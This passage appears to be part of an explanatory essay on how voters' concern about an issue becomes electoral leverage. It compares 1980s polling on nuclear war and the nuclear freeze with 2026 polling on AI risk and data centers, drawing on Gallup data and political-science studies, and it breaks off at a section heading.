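# Issue Salience and Electoral Leverage: Nuclear War in the 1980s and AI Risk Today

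## How a public worry becomes a threat to a politician

Issue salience is the weight voters give an issue compared with other issues. It is separate from which side they take, so a person can favor a policy for decades without letting it affect a vote. Electoral leverage is the power of an issue's supporters to make a politician expect to lose votes, money or office by opposing them. Some causes with small followings have much more leverage than others with broad public support. Political scientists have studied how salience relates to leverage since at least the 1960s, mostly by comparing surveys with election results and the laws that legislatures pass.

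The nuclear freeze was a proposal in the early 1980s that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Americans ranked nuclear war far higher among their concerns then than they rank AI now, and candidates of both parties changed what they said about nuclear war. But most people who feared it did little about it. *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, a review by the psychologist Fiske of the evidence on ordinary adults, found that they believed such a war would be horrific but showed relatively little emotion and took relatively little action.

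AI catastrophic risk is the danger that advanced AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale. Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI regulated, but very few name AI as the problem that matters most to them. Much of the local politics of AI is about a different issue, opposition to building data centers, the large computing sites that AI runs on. People usually oppose them over electricity bills, water, land and noise. A voter angry about a power bill and a voter afraid of losing control of AI may both tell a pollster that they worry about AI.

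### Side, strength, rank and vote

A headline such as "most voters support regulation" gives the direction of opinion, meaning which side people take. In *Transcript*, the text of a Harvard lecture on public opinion, Patterson treats intensity and salience as attributes of an opinion alongside direction. The lecture cites a 2014 poll in which 46 percent said undocumented immigrants should have the right to live and work legally in the United States and 50 percent said they should not. Those percentages don't show how many people on either side cared much.

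Intensity is how strongly a person holds a view, and it can differ from salience. Someone may detest changing the clocks twice a year and still rank it twentieth among their concerns. Rank also depends on what else is happening. Alexander Kustov and James Dennison note in Good Authority (2024), a site where political scientists write for the public, that people have limited attention, so an economic crisis or a pandemic can lower immigration's rank for a while even if nobody's view of immigration has changed.

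A politician most needs to know whether an issue changes votes, and people's own statements about its importance are a poor guide to that. In *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, Leeper and Robison tested 48 issue questions from eight academic surveys of American voters, taken during presidential elections between 1980 and 2008. For each question, they measured how much closer a respondent stood to one presidential candidate than to the other. They then checked whether that closeness predicted the vote better among people who called the issue personally important. It clearly did in 8 of the 48 cases, when chance alone would have produced two or three. In 12 cases, closeness predicted the vote less well among those people. On average, closeness had about 5 percent more influence on the vote among people who rated the issue's importance above the median than among those who rated it below.

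Leeper and Robison followed this with an experiment in which a national sample chose between invented candidates. They set the candidates' positions on five issues at random, so respondents could not simply be adopting the views of a candidate they already liked. The result was much the same. Their survey estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect, but they give little reason to infer "this will decide my vote" from "this is very important to me". A later study of COVID-19 policy and the 2020 election, *Still not important enough*, likewise calls the evidence that importance increases issue voting "mixed at best".

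An average can also hide a small number of single-issue voters, who will change or withhold a vote because of a candidate's stand on one issue. Kustov and Dennison give the examples of gun control and legal immigration reform, which have majority support in polls but face opposition from small, highly motivated groups when bills are proposed.

### The chain from worry to lost seat

A public worry can unseat an officeholder only if voters rank the issue high, see a difference between the candidates on it, and hold the officeholder responsible. There must also be enough of these voters, in a close enough race, to change the result.

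Political scientists have a standard way of writing down how the first two conditions work together. In the version that Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, sets out, a voter's liking for a candidate depends on the distance between the voter's position and the candidate's on every issue, with each distance multiplied by the weight the voter gives that issue. In its simplest form:

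liking = constant + B × (sum over all issues of weight × distance) + other influences

B is negative because voters like a candidate less the further the candidate's position is from their own. Each voter's weights add up to 1, so a voter who puts more weight on one issue has less to put on the rest.

A voter choosing between two candidates is in effect comparing two of these sums. If both candidates hold the same position on an issue, its term is the same in both sums and cancels out, whatever its weight. Someone terrified of nuclear war who faces two supporters of the freeze has to choose between them on other grounds. An officeholder can therefore escape the threat by moving to the opponent's position, or at least sounding as if they have. When that happens, the issue's supporters have had leverage without changing any votes, so their influence won't show up in election returns.

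Voters also have to notice the difference. Leeper and Robison stress that issue voting requires people to compare their own views with the candidates', and many people know little about politics. Some wrongly assume that a candidate they like agrees with them. One shortcut is to rely on issue ownership, the advantage a party has when voters trust it more than its rival to handle an issue. According to Kustov and Dennison, this advantage grows out of a party's history with the issue and changes slowly. Republicans have long emphasized national security, for instance, and Democrats social welfare. On a new issue, voters may have no party reputation to go by.

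Responsibility is harder to establish for a danger than for an event. Wlezien observes that people may object to outcomes more often than to policies themselves. A recession is an outcome, and voters can punish the party in power for it. When a nuclear war has not happened or an AI system has not escaped control, voters can only argue about a forecast. A member of Congress can also reasonably say that a treaty was the president's responsibility or that the other chamber killed the bill.

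Each condition shrinks the group. Suppose 20 percent of voters in a district rank an issue high. If half of them see a difference between the candidates, and half of those who see it also blame the incumbent, 5 percent of the district's voters remain.

### Counting the votes

A simple formula turns that remaining group into a number that a campaign manager would recognize:

loss of margin = 2 × (share of voters for whom the issue decides) × (net share of them who switch to the opponent)

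The 2 is there because a voter who switches takes one vote from the officeholder and gives one to the opponent. "Net" means the share who switch to the opponent minus the share who switch to the officeholder. People who would have voted the same way anyway count in neither group. This excludes many people who vote on the issue, because the officeholder loses no additional votes from those who already supported the opponent.

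In one invented example, the issue decides the vote for only 1 percent of the electorate, but a net 60 percent of those voters switch to the opponent. The incumbent loses 2 × 0.01 × 0.60, or 1.2 percentage points of margin. In a second invented example, the issue decides the vote for 26 percent of the electorate, but those voters split far more evenly, and a net 10 percent switch. The incumbent loses 2 × 0.26 × 0.10, or 5.2 points. These losses would affect three imaginary incumbents as follows.

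| Expected margin without the issue | After a loss of 1.2 points | After a loss of 5.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | loses by 0.2 | loses by 4.2 |
| 4 points | wins by 2.8 | loses by 1.2 |
| 30 points | wins by 28.8 | wins by 24.8 |

The incumbent with a 30-point lead can ignore both groups. At 10 percent net switching, the incumbent would lose at most 20 points of that lead, even if the issue decided every vote in the district. At 60 percent, the issue would have to decide the votes of a quarter of the electorate before the seat was in danger.

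The 5.2-point loss is also the less reliable of the two, because it depends on a small difference between two larger flows of voters, and a small error in that difference can change the result. If the net share were 5 percent instead of 10, the loss would be 2.6 points and the incumbent with a 4-point lead would still win. If people who care about the issue divided evenly, the loss would be zero, no matter how many of them there were.

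The formula leaves out several ways in which an issue can hurt a politician. A supporter who stays home in disgust reduces the politician's margin by one vote, compared with two for a supporter who switches to the opponent, but a demoralized party can lose many votes this way. The formula also omits money. Donors who care about a single issue can give to a challenger or to a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The super PAC's advertisements need not mention the issue.

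A small group of voters has more influence in a primary because fewer people vote. If the same committed 1 percent all vote in one party's primary, where turnout is a fifth of the general election's, they make up 5 percent of the voters. At 60 percent net switching in a two-way race, they move the margin by 6 points. An incumbent with a 30-point lead in the general election may only need to worry about the primary.

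The formula does not apply to ballot measures, which are binding or advisory questions put directly to voters at an election. People can vote for a measure without giving up the candidate they prefer on everything else.

The formula also counts actual votes, whereas leverage depends on the votes a politician expects to lose. A nervous incumbent may give in to a group that could never have carried out its threat, and a complacent one may recognize a real threat too late. Politicians base this expectation partly on polls, so what pollsters ask matters a good deal.

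### Three ways of asking what matters

George Gallup began asking the most-important-problem question in the 1930s. Its usual wording is "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words, without suggestions from the pollster, so any issue they name must already have been on their minds. The long run of surveys also lets researchers compare decades.

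The "most important problem" survey question is a weaker measure of salience than it looks. Wlezien argues in a 2005 paper in *Electoral Studies* that the answers mix how important an issue is to people with how badly it is going at the moment. He multiplies the two, so an issue with an importance of 0.9 and a problem level of 0.1 scores 0.09, the same as one with an importance of 0.1 and a problem level of 0.9. Respondents then name only the highest-scoring issue, so an issue can drop out of the answers because another got worse.

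Wlezien tested the argument on Gallup data from 1973 to 2000, using leading economic indicators as a proxy for the state of the economy and Americans' net dislike of Russia as a proxy for the severity of the security threat. Together these accounted for just over 73 percent of the variation in economic answers and just under 60 percent of the variation in foreign affairs answers. Real changes in importance could explain at most the remaining variation, which also includes survey error. When the economy worsened, fewer people named defense, whatever they thought of the Russians. This matters for reading the polls of the early 1980s, because people worried about both unemployment and nuclear war could name only one.

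Asking for the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" does not solve this. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that the two questions produce strikingly similar answers, and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, suggests that people sometimes name whatever they think tops the national agenda rather than their own priorities. Respondents who named issues prominent in Britain's 2005 campaign often had no particular knowledge of them.

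The words "this country" and "today" cause a separate problem for nuclear war and AI. In September 2009, Yeager, Larson and colleagues randomly gave people different versions of the question, as reported in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (2011). With the traditional wording, 1 percent named global warming or the environment and 49 percent named the economy or unemployment. The environment rose to 7 percent when the question was about the world today and to 14 percent when it was about the world in the future. A fourth group was asked to name the most serious problem the world would face in the future if nobody stopped it. In that group, 25 percent named the environment, more than any other problem, and 10 percent named the economy. A telephone survey two months later found a similar increase for the environment, from 2 percent to 21 percent.

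So a very low figure on the traditional question is compatible with widespread concern about a distant, worldwide danger. But the new wording does not raise the figure much for every such danger. In the same experiment, nuclear weapons went from roughly zero to 2 percent. Yeager and colleagues also measured which dangers people name, rather than how those dangers affect their votes. Three quarters of respondents in the telephone survey wanted the federal government to put a lot or a great deal of effort into such future problems, but this shows only which policy direction they favored, not how much it would influence their vote.

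A closed-list question asks people to choose the most important issue from a list the pollster supplies. Because people must choose, the answers show how issues rank, and they are easy to count. But the list shapes the result. An issue missing from it gets no responses or is counted under "other", while listing an issue reminds people of it in a way an open question would not. Splitting a subject in two, such as the economy into "jobs" and "inflation", can keep it from ranking first. Two closed-list polls are comparable only when their lists are nearly identical.

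A factor question asks whether one named issue was a factor in the person's vote, without making it compete with others. Its wording is the closest to the act of voting, and it can pick up a concern that many people rank fourth or fifth. It also produces large numbers very easily, because a respondent can say yes to ten issues in a row, and a yes may come from someone who has never voted for the other party and never will. Good Authority's *What voters say is important doesn't actually affect their vote* (2024) extends the warning from Leeper and Robison's work to this kind of question: people are bad at explaining their own choices, and asking them directly whether something would change their vote does not solve that problem.

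A voter might worry about AI, worry more about rent, and have voted for the same party since 1996. This voter would name rent in answer to an open question, choose housing from a closed list if it was included, and might well say yes to a factor question about AI. All three answers would be honest, but this voter would count as zero in the formula above. To estimate the formula's second term, a researcher would have to find out how people would have voted otherwise, which requires an experiment, repeated interviews with the same people, or a comparison of districts.

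### Salience and what politicians do

Leverage should affect policy as well as elections. If politicians fear voters mainly on the issues voters care about, policy should follow public opinion more closely on those issues. Most political scientists who study the question think it does, but they disagree about how much.

Page and Shapiro, in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared American opinion and policy from 1935 to 1979. The two tended to move in the same direction, especially after large, stable changes of opinion on salient issues. Opinion seemed to affect policy more than the reverse.

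Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, estimated public support for 39 policies in each US state. Policy responded strongly to opinion, with states more likely to have a policy when more of their residents supported it. Yet policy matched the majority's wishes only about half the time, roughly what a coin toss would achieve. Both findings can be true if support raises the odds of a policy but a bare majority is seldom enough to get it.

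Other measurements are somewhat higher. A similar European study found a match 63 percent of the time, according to *Responding to whom?*, an experimental study of how decision-makers respond to interest groups and the public. Matsusaka (2024) studied 32 laws in nine US states where citizens can force a referendum by collecting signatures. Across 4,094 votes, legislators sided with majority opinion in their districts 66 percent of the time.

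It is harder to estimate how much salience adds to these figures. Lax and Phillips found that policy was more likely to match public opinion on more salient issues. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a later study of seven prominent questions in health and immigration policy, confirms that the mismatch between policy and opinion persists but finds that it has shrunk somewhat over time. States were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was large, which is mildly encouraging for supporters of AI regulation.

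*Democracy's Denominator* found little or no relationship between public opinion and policy across hundreds of issues on the US national agenda between 1947 and 2000. Much of the disagreement with studies that found a stronger link may come from how researchers pick their issues. Those who start from existing polls get the subjects pollsters thought worth asking about, which are mostly the ones already in the news, while a sample drawn from the government's whole agenda includes many that few voters have ever considered.

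Wlezien analyzed US defense spending from 1973 to 1994, a period that includes the freeze. Appropriations rose faster when more of the public wanted higher spending, and the yearly change was about $11 billion higher, in 1987 dollars, under Republican presidents. Adding the share of people who named defense as the most important problem did not improve the prediction. After Wlezien removed the part of that share that the economy and dislike of Russia could explain, there was a weak sign that politicians followed opinion more closely when the remainder was high, as expected. This result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

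## How high nuclear war ranked among voters' concerns

In polls, nuclear war ranked higher among voters' concerns in the middle of the 1980s than at the start. When asked for the country's most important problem in October 1982, a few weeks before most of the nuclear freeze ballot measures passed, about twenty times as many Americans named unemployment as named war. Nuclear war drew level with unemployment only around January 1985, two months after voters re-elected Ronald Reagan. A common account of the freeze is therefore better supported for the middle of the decade than for the start. It holds that candidates changed their positions because nuclear war was a top concern of voters.

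### Gallup's readings

The best series of comparable figures comes from Gallup's most-important-problem question in its standard wording. *Attitudes toward the most important problem facing the country*, a table in the American yearbook Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics, gives the results from October 1982 onward. Its category for war is "Fear of war/nuclear war; international tensions". The last column below totals the answers about unemployment, prices and taxes, the federal deficit, and the economy in general. All figures are percentages.

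| Survey | War, nuclear war, international tensions | Other foreign affairs | Unemployment | All economic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1982 | 3 | 2 | 61 | 94 |
| April 1983 | 11 | 2 | 54 | 85 |
| October 1983 | 14 | 7 | 41 | 61 |
| February 1984 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 56 |
| January 1985 | 27 | no figure | 20 | 55 |
| July 1986 | 22 | no figure | 23 | 47 |
| April 1987 | 23 | no figure | 13 | 39 |
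| September 1988 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 35 |

War tied with three other problems for fifth place in October 1982. A year later it ranked second, but 27 points behind unemployment. It ranked first in January 1985, second by one point in July 1986, and first again in April 1987.

Some of the jump from 11 to 27 percent during 1984 probably comes from the way Gallup sorted the answers. In February 1984 a separate 11 percent named foreign affairs. That category has no figures from 1985 to 1987, when the war category was at its highest, so Gallup may have begun counting those answers under "international tensions". Adding the two categories together gives 5, 13, 21, 22, 27, 22, 23 and 9 percent. By this combined measure, most of the rise took place between October 1982 and October 1983, and the peak in January 1985 was only 5 points above the previous reading.

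One Gallup survey from the peak years, taken in January 1986, counted nuclear war separately from other international tensions. International tensions as a whole led the list, named by 30 percent of Americans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). Only 11 percent named nuclear war or the arms race, while 6 percent named terrorism and 5 percent the Middle East. Nuclear war by itself therefore ranked below unemployment and the fear of recession, at 18 percent, and level with the budget deficit, at 11 percent.

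The ranking also depends on how finely the economic answers are divided. In January 1985 they added up to 55 percent, twice the figure for war, although some people were counted more than once. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, compared nuclear war with jobs and the economy as a whole in 69 polls from 1982 to 1994 that asked for the country's top concern. The economy led every year, and nuclear war came closest in 1985.

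### Other ways of asking

The best evidence for the common account is a survey of 1,017 adults that John Phelan, chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, presented at a conference on economic policy in early 1985. *Public Expects Healthier Economy* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) reported that 26 percent named nuclear war as the country's chief concern, up from 17 percent in 1982. The share naming unemployment fell from 46 percent to 24 percent over the same period. Nuclear war's 2-point lead is too small to establish with a sample of that size.

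The newspaper did not print the question. It probably differed from Gallup's, since 17 percent is far above the 3 percent Gallup found in October 1982. The gap could have arisen if respondents chose from a list that included nuclear war.

Gallup got a much higher figure in the autumn of 1982 when it asked a narrower question. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey* is based on Gallup interviews with 1,547 adults in late October and November. Unemployment was again the top national problem, but when interviewers asked about the biggest foreign policy problem, about 25 percent of the public named war or the arms race, more than named anything else. Gallup's broader question, asked within a few weeks of this survey, produced a figure of 3 percent, but it allowed people to name unemployment.

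Several magazines asked people about their fear of nuclear war without asking them to rank it against other concerns. TIME's *America's Fretful Mood*, published near the end of Reagan's first year in office, found that 63 percent saw a real chance of nuclear war somewhere in the world within five years. The question measured how likely people thought war was, including wars the United States would not have fought in. From 1983 to 1985, TIME's pollsters also asked people how much each of a series of issues worried them. In June 1983, 51 percent worried "a lot" about the possibility of nuclear war.

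In December 1983 that figure was 60 percent. Powell also cites a poll taken on December 8, the day TIME's survey ended, in which 18 percent chose nuclear war as the country's top concern and 52 percent chose economic problems. Many people who worried a lot about nuclear war must have ranked another issue first.

| Date | Question | Nuclear war | Main rival | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1981 | Is there a real chance of nuclear war somewhere in the world within five years? | 63% yes | none | TIME |
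| 1982 | What is the country's chief concern? (exact wording not printed) | 17% | unemployment, 46% | Los Angeles Times |
| October–November 1982 | What is the biggest foreign policy problem? | about 25%, including the arms race | other foreign policy problems | Chicago Council on Global Affairs |
| June 1983 | Does it worry "you personally a lot, a little, or not at all"? | 51% a lot | none | Powell |
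| September 1983 | Same question | 59% a lot | none | Powell |
| December 1983 | Same question | 60% a lot | none | Powell |
| December 1983 | What is the top concern for the country? | 18% | the economy, 52% | Powell |
| January 1985 | Same question as in the 1982 stock exchange survey | 26% | unemployment, 24% | Los Angeles Times |
| January 1986 | Gallup's most-important-problem question | 11%, including the arms race | unemployment and recession, 18% | Los Angeles Times |

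Nuclear war narrowly ranked as the top concern on the stock exchange's question in January 1985. On Gallup's question, it ranked first in January 1985 and April 1987 only if answers about other international tensions are counted with it and the economic answers are not combined. In late 1982, it ranked first among foreign policy problems.

Nuclear war did not rank first as the country's most important problem in the eyes of the public in 1982, 1983 or 1984, years that include both national elections in which the freeze was prominent. It very likely did not rank first in 1980 or 1981 either, since Gallup, summarizing its long series, describes economic issues as especially dominant in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Exit polls in 1984 asked voters about their own choices, not about the country's most important problem.

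### Why so few people named it

In *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions*, published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick (1986) examined how well open questions captured the nuclear threat. Surveys from the period suggest several reasons why so few respondents mentioned a danger that frightened so many people.

Competition from economic concerns explains much of nuclear war's ranking. More than a tenth of the American workforce was unemployed in the autumn of 1982. Gallup recorded up to three problems per person, so someone who feared both a layoff and a nuclear war could name both, but few people did. The answers listed for October 1982 add up to about 110 percent, which means most people gave only one.

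As the economy recovered, nuclear war rose in the rankings even though the public did not think it more likely. Powell averaged the answers to 44 survey questions about whether a nuclear war was likely or inevitable. About 40 percent of respondents thought so in 1982, the highest figure for any year from 1980 to 1991, and about 39 percent did in 1983. The questions asked about different time spans, so small changes mean little, but the averages show no increase that could explain why war and foreign affairs together rose from 5 to 21 percent on Gallup's question. Economic answers to that question fell by 33 points over the same year.

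Phelan drew the same conclusion from the stock exchange survey in 1985, telling reporters that worry about "being vaporized depends on whether your stomach is full or empty". His conclusion fits Wlezien's finding that fewer people named defense when the economy got worse.

The words "this country" and "today" may also have discouraged respondents from naming nuclear war, but mentions of nuclear weapons barely rose when Yeager and colleagues tried different wording in 2009. The Cold War had been over for almost two decades by then, so the same change might have made a larger difference in 1983.

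Some people tried not to think about nuclear war. In the autumn of 1981, *Newsweek* asked Americans to choose among three statements on the subject. Only 18 percent said they frequently thought and worried about it, while 47 percent said they were concerned but tried to put it out of their minds. By March 1982 the figures were 19 and 49 percent, according to Powell. Many people in the second group would probably not mention nuclear war in answer to an open-ended question.

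### What people believed and did

*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviews more than 50 surveys and experiments on the typical American adult's response to the threat. People in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, on average, and a Chicago sample put it at one in two. About 70 percent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor, up from about 40 percent in the 1950s.

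Together, these answers imply that the typical person expected about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. Fiske compares this person to a friend with cancer who has been given the same odds. The friend admits to being afraid when asked, but seldom thinks about the illness and carries on with normal life.

Most adults seldom worried about nuclear war, or didn't worry about it very much. More than half told TIME's interviewers that they worried "a lot", but the interviewers had just mentioned nuclear war, and they asked how much people worried rather than how often. Both findings are consistent with people fearing nuclear war strongly when something reminded them of it and mostly not fearing it otherwise.

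Fiske reports that 77 percent supported a mutual nuclear freeze, with few differences by sex, age, income or education. Yet most people did not write to newspapers or their representatives, join or give money to antinuclear groups, or sign petitions.

Fiske points out that this is less strange than it seems, because most people do little in politics apart from voting, if they vote at all. There was also no evidence that people thought their actions would make a difference. But for a politician, it meant the 77 percent would be mostly silent between elections.

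The antinuclear activists in these studies held only somewhat stronger opinions than everyone else. They stood out because they thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day and believed that citizens working together could help prevent it. People who built shelters and stored food also tended to rate nuclear war as likely, but they believed that it was survivable and could not be prevented. Thinking more about the danger could therefore lead people to quite different actions, depending on what they already believed.

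### What moved the ranking

Fear of the Soviet Union did not help arms control at first. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' 1978 survey, so few people volunteered war as a foreign policy concern that the report did not list it separately. At the end of 1979, while Iranian militants were holding American hostages in Tehran, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. According to the Council, military security then became an obsession with the American public and played a considerable part in the 1980 election. Reagan won that election while promising a stronger defense, and public demand for more military spending peaked in January 1981, the month he took office.

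By November 1981 that demand had fallen by about half. Reagan was building up the armed forces at an unprecedented peacetime pace, and relations with Moscow were tense. The Council says the buildup made Americans feel more secure militarily, but that the buildup and the tension also made them increasingly preoccupied with peace and arms control.

Reagan's language may have added to anxiety about nuclear war. Before becoming president, he had talked about winning a nuclear war as a real possibility, and in March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". Surveys cannot separate the effect of such remarks from that of the missiles and the diplomatic breakdown around them. The recession kept this anxiety low in Gallup's rankings until 1983.

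The share of Americans who told TIME's pollsters that nuclear war worried them a lot rose from 51 percent in June 1983 to 59 percent in late September, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace on September 1. According to a Gallup retrospective, unemployment was still the leading problem in 1984, but the economy was recovering, and Reagan's approval rating had climbed from as low as 35 percent in 1983 to 55 percent by June 1984.

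Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev held their first summit in Geneva in November 1985, but war was still at 23 percent on Gallup's question in April 1987. The two leaders signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles that December, and by September 1988 the figure had fallen to 5 percent.

Improved relations with Moscow are a more plausible cause of this drop than the economy. Economic answers also fell, from 39 percent to 35, so growing concern about the economy cannot explain it.

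Another Gallup series followed events more closely. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith 2003) reprints the answers to a question about whether the coming year would be peaceful, troubled by international discord, or much the same. In late 1983, 55 percent expected a troubled year. That share was 31 percent just before the Geneva summit, then 56 percent in the weeks after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 ended without an agreement. It was 25 percent in the week before the missile treaty and 19 percent a year later. The question covers every kind of international trouble, so nuclear fears account for only part of these swings.

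### The Day After

On November 20, 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States and its aftermath. About 100 million people watched. Supporters of arms control hoped it would rouse the public, and conservatives attacked it as propaganda. Social scientists surveyed people before the broadcast and from minutes to months after it, in samples that ranged from single classrooms to the whole country. Fiske found scores of these studies, more than on any other subject in the review.

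After the film, people reported thinking more about nuclear war and were much less likely to say that they put it out of their minds. People who had not watched also thought about it more, which suggests that the news coverage mattered more than the film. The effect faded within several weeks.

Viewers also became more pessimistic about the aftermath of an attack, including food supplies, medical care and their own chances of survival. Some studies found that people felt more worried or hopeless, but the results for emotions were mixed.

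Across more than a dozen studies, the film had essentially no effect on attitudes to arms control or defense spending, on how likely people thought a nuclear war was, or on whether they felt able to influence the government. Many of the people studied already supported a freeze, so there was limited room for support to grow, and the film did not discuss policy. A 1970 study of an earlier documentary, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, had likewise found more anxiety but no change in policy preferences.

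The White House, Congress, the networks and the newspapers did not receive a flood of letters or calls either. People did call a toll-free number given on television and contact antinuclear groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, mostly to ask for information.

National polls show the same thing. In TIME's polls, 59 percent of people worried a lot in September and 60 percent in December. On December 8, 18 percent chose nuclear war as their top concern, double Powell's average for 1983. The film may have briefly raised the figure, or the difference may only be due to the questions asked. By February 1984, Gallup's figure for war was 11 percent, slightly lower than before the broadcast. The film was one of the most-watched programs in American history, but any increase in concern it caused lasted only a few weeks, and the next national election was almost a year away.

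### The Cuban missile crisis

Public concern had risen and collapsed even faster two decades earlier. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for about a week the public knew that the two countries were close to war. Smith traces Cuba's place in the answers to Gallup's most-important-problem question:

| Survey | Cuba | All foreign affairs |
|---|---|---|
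| August 1962 | 2% | 51% |
| September 1962 | 24% | 65% |
| October 1962 | 25% | 66% |
| November 1962 | 31% | 72% |
| December 1962 | 21% | 61% |
| March 1964 | 4% | 28% |

Most of the increase came before President Kennedy announced on October 22 that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba. By then, newspapers had been reporting on the Soviet buildup for weeks, and Kennedy had spoken about it publicly twice. In November, another 21 percent of answers were about the Cold War or the threat of war in general. By September 1963, the share of answers about Cuba had fallen to 3 percent.

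Even at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, fewer people were preoccupied with nuclear war than later accounts suggest. Researchers from the National Opinion Research Center, a survey institute in Chicago, interviewed 547 people in two Illinois communities between October 27 and November 4, 1962. Forty-one percent mentioned Cuba when describing what had been on their minds most that week. Only 2 percent of all the worries respondents mentioned were about surviving a war. About one in nine respondents had done anything differently because of the crisis, and 4 percent had taken steps related to safety or survival.

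In January 1963, the institute asked a national sample to choose the most important of eight issues, and 24 percent chose the danger of a world war. Only communism in the United States ranked higher, at 31 percent. The list left out unemployment, which concerned voters more than war in 1982, so the poll cannot show how the two would have compared in 1963.

The peaceful outcome seems to have reassured people. In the Illinois interviews, 45 percent said that the Cuban situation had reduced the chances of war with Russia, while 28 percent said that it had increased them. In September 1961, Gallup found that 53 percent of Americans expected another world war within five years. In April 1963, only 24 percent did. Kennedy's approval rating had slid to 61 percent in October 1962 but rose to 74 percent a month later.

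Nuclear war ranked much higher in 1959 than it ever did in the 1980s. Boyer (1984) reports in *From Activism to Apathy* that 64 percent of Americans that year listed war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem. By 1965 the figure had fallen to 16 percent, and soon afterward the issue disappeared from the list. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and many people took it as the start of disarmament. But both governments kept testing weapons underground and rapidly building new ones. The Student Peace Union, whose national conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, disbanded after only 25 came in the spring of 1964.

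## How high AI ranks among voters' concerns

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, but only about 1 percent name technology of any kind when Gallup asks for the country's most important problem. Even in October 1982, when unemployment was by far the most common answer, 3 percent named war or international tensions.

Polls taken around the November 2026 midterm elections seem to contradict one another because the pollsters asked different questions. One pollster found that AI drove the votes of 1 percent of respondents, while television networks reported that more than half of voters considered data centers a major factor. Some questions are much better than others at showing whether AI could lose a politician votes.

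### How many people worry

In the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research's October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac University poll a month earlier, 73 percent said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

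Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). Americans leaned negative in all five, so the result does not depend on one poll's wording.

Quinnipiac's 73 percent includes people who were only somewhat concerned about AI, while TIME's 60 percent in December 1983 counted only people who worried "a lot" about nuclear war. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that AI frightens more people today than nuclear war did then.

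Support for government action has grown quickly. In an Ipsos survey in late January 2026, 72 percent agreed that the government should act to prevent job losses due to AI, and 18 percent disagreed. When Ipsos asked the same question in April 2023, 43 percent were in favor and 42 percent were against, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*. People tend to agree with statements in polls, which may inflate both figures but can't explain the 29-point rise.

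Voters were also willing to see AI companies punished. After the midterms, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people which industries Democrats should crack down on. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Newsweek). The same respondents had ranked AI last among the things that drove their vote.

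### Gallup's open question

Gallup still asks its most-important-problem question in the standard wording and still lets people name more than one problem. The closest it has to a category for AI is "Advancement of computers/technology". These are some of the September 2026 results from Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a running table of the answers:

| Answer | September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The government, poor leadership | 30% |
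| Cost of living, inflation | 13% |
| The economy in general | 11% |
| Immigration | 10% |
| War in the Middle East | 7% |
| Health care | 3% |
| Unemployment, jobs | 1% |
| Crime, violence | 1% |
| Abortion | 1% |
| Advancement of computers and technology | 1% |
| Guns, gun control | less than 0.5% |

The technology category doesn't match AI exactly. It presumably includes people who are upset about smartphones or social media, and it may leave out people who fear losing their jobs to AI and answer "jobs". But adding all the unemployment answers to all the technology answers would give only 2 percent in September, and no more than about 3 percent in any month from January on. A larger group could be among the people who named the cost of living, if they were thinking of their electricity bills. But they would be voting on prices, and a candidate could satisfy them without addressing the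 dangers of AI.

Competition from economic concerns explains AI's low rank less well than it explained nuclear war's in 1982. Economic answers came to 31 percent in September 2026, lower than in any of the 1980s Gallup surveys discussed earlier. The largest group of answers was about government and poor leadership. Some people who gave those answers may have been angry about how politicians were handling AI, but Gallup's published categories can't show how many.

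An issue can rank low among voters' concerns and still constrain politicians. Crime and abortion were also at 1 percent in September, and guns were below half a percent, yet few candidates in competitive races would feel free to take any position they liked on these issues. All three have organized supporters and opponents who vote on them. Unlike AI, they also have a long record of elections in which candidates suffered for taking the wrong side.

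The number of answers people may give also makes a large difference to how often they name an issue. For *2026*, a poll about the public's priorities for the year, AP-NORC asked people in December 2025 to name up to five issues that the government should work on. Of those interviewed, 44 percent named immigration and 41 percent named health care. In Gallup's January survey, the figures were 10 percent and 5 percent. AI would probably also score higher if people could list five priorities, but so would the issues ahead of it.

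The words "this country today" in Gallup's question may also reduce mentions of AI. When Yeager and colleagues asked about the world's future instead, mentions of the environment rose steeply, but mentions of nuclear weapons hardly rose. The same experiment with AI would show whether its mentions rise steeply too or, like those of nuclear weapons, barely change.

### When the pollster supplies the list

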